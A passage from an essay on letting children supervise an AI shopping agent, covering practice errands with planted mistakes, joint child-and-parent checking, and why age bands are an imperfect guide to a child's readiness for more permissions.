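But restrictions don't have to prevent learning. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to follow the staged rules and take driver training, did better in their licence examinations than those aged 18 to 24, who didn't have to do either. Teenagers who apply early may differ in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the rules.

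Supervised practice is also only a partial solution. *Learning to Drive Safely* reports that new drivers still crash often when they start driving alone, despite longer learner periods and more practice with adults. A child whose parent has always checked the order may likewise make more mistakes when the parent stops.

Ordinary errands also give a child little practice at catching mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 4% of errands, a child who reviews 50 of them will see about two mistakes. A practice mode that planted a mistake in every fifth errand would give her ten, and could show her afterwards which ones she had missed. Zhao describes a similar idea, *scaffolding*, in which a system helps children make their own decisions by building on what they already know.

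Children can also practise on real orders if an adult checks them too. Suppose a child catches 30% of mistakes and a parent independently catches 80%. The parent alone misses 20%, while together they miss 14% (0.7 × 0.2). But if the parent relaxes because the child has already checked, and catches only 70%, together they miss 21% (0.7 × 0.3), which is worse than the parent checking alone. The agent could prevent this by hiding the child's answer until the parent has decided. They could then compare answers, so the child learns what she missed before the agent pays.

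### What about children who are ahead or behind?

Age bands put children with very different abilities in the same group. Suppose scores on a test of supervision average 50 at age 9, 60 at age 13 and 70 at age 16, with a standard deviation of 10 at each age, and a child needs at least 60 to supervise small purchases well. These numbers are invented, but the overlap in scores between ages is realistic.

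| Age | Share who can supervise small purchases |
|---|---|
| 9 | 16% |
| 13 | 50% |
| 16 | 84% |

A minimum age of 13 would exclude the one in six 9-year-olds who are ready and admit the half of 13-year-olds who are not. Raising it to 16 would exclude all 13-year-olds, including the half who are ready. No single age avoids both errors. Scores overlap enough that a randomly chosen 9-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 13-year-old about 24% of the time.

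Age is a useful guide when a company knows nothing else about a child, but it doesn't prove what that child can do. *Age and developmental stages*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), calls age ranges an imperfect guide to an individual child but allows companies to use them when deciding what is broadly appropriate.

Age could set the starting permissions, and the child's record of catching mistakes could change them. A 9-year-old who reliably finds planted mistakes might get a 5-dollar allowance at one familiar shop. A 16-year-old who keeps approving wrong addresses might again need an adult to check them, while still making her own payments.

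This would be easier if families could change one permission at a time. Wheeler and colleagues suggest something similar for adults, who could hand over the work but choose where the agent has to stop for approval. If a teenager is careful with money but careless with messages, the family could let them buy a present without help and check only what the agent writes to Sam's mother.

A capable child should get more freedom mainly for actions that risk only her own money. Even a very able 9-year-old can't know whether an unfamiliar seller will misuse Sam's address, so a high score on a supervision test doesn't justify letting her send it.

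Someone also has to decide when a child has earned more freedom, and the company that sells the agent has a financial interest in granting it early. 5Rights Foundation (2026) argues that commercial incentives and default settings shouldn't determine the balance between children's autonomy and their protection. A company could run the practice errands and report the results, but leave the decision to the child and a parent.
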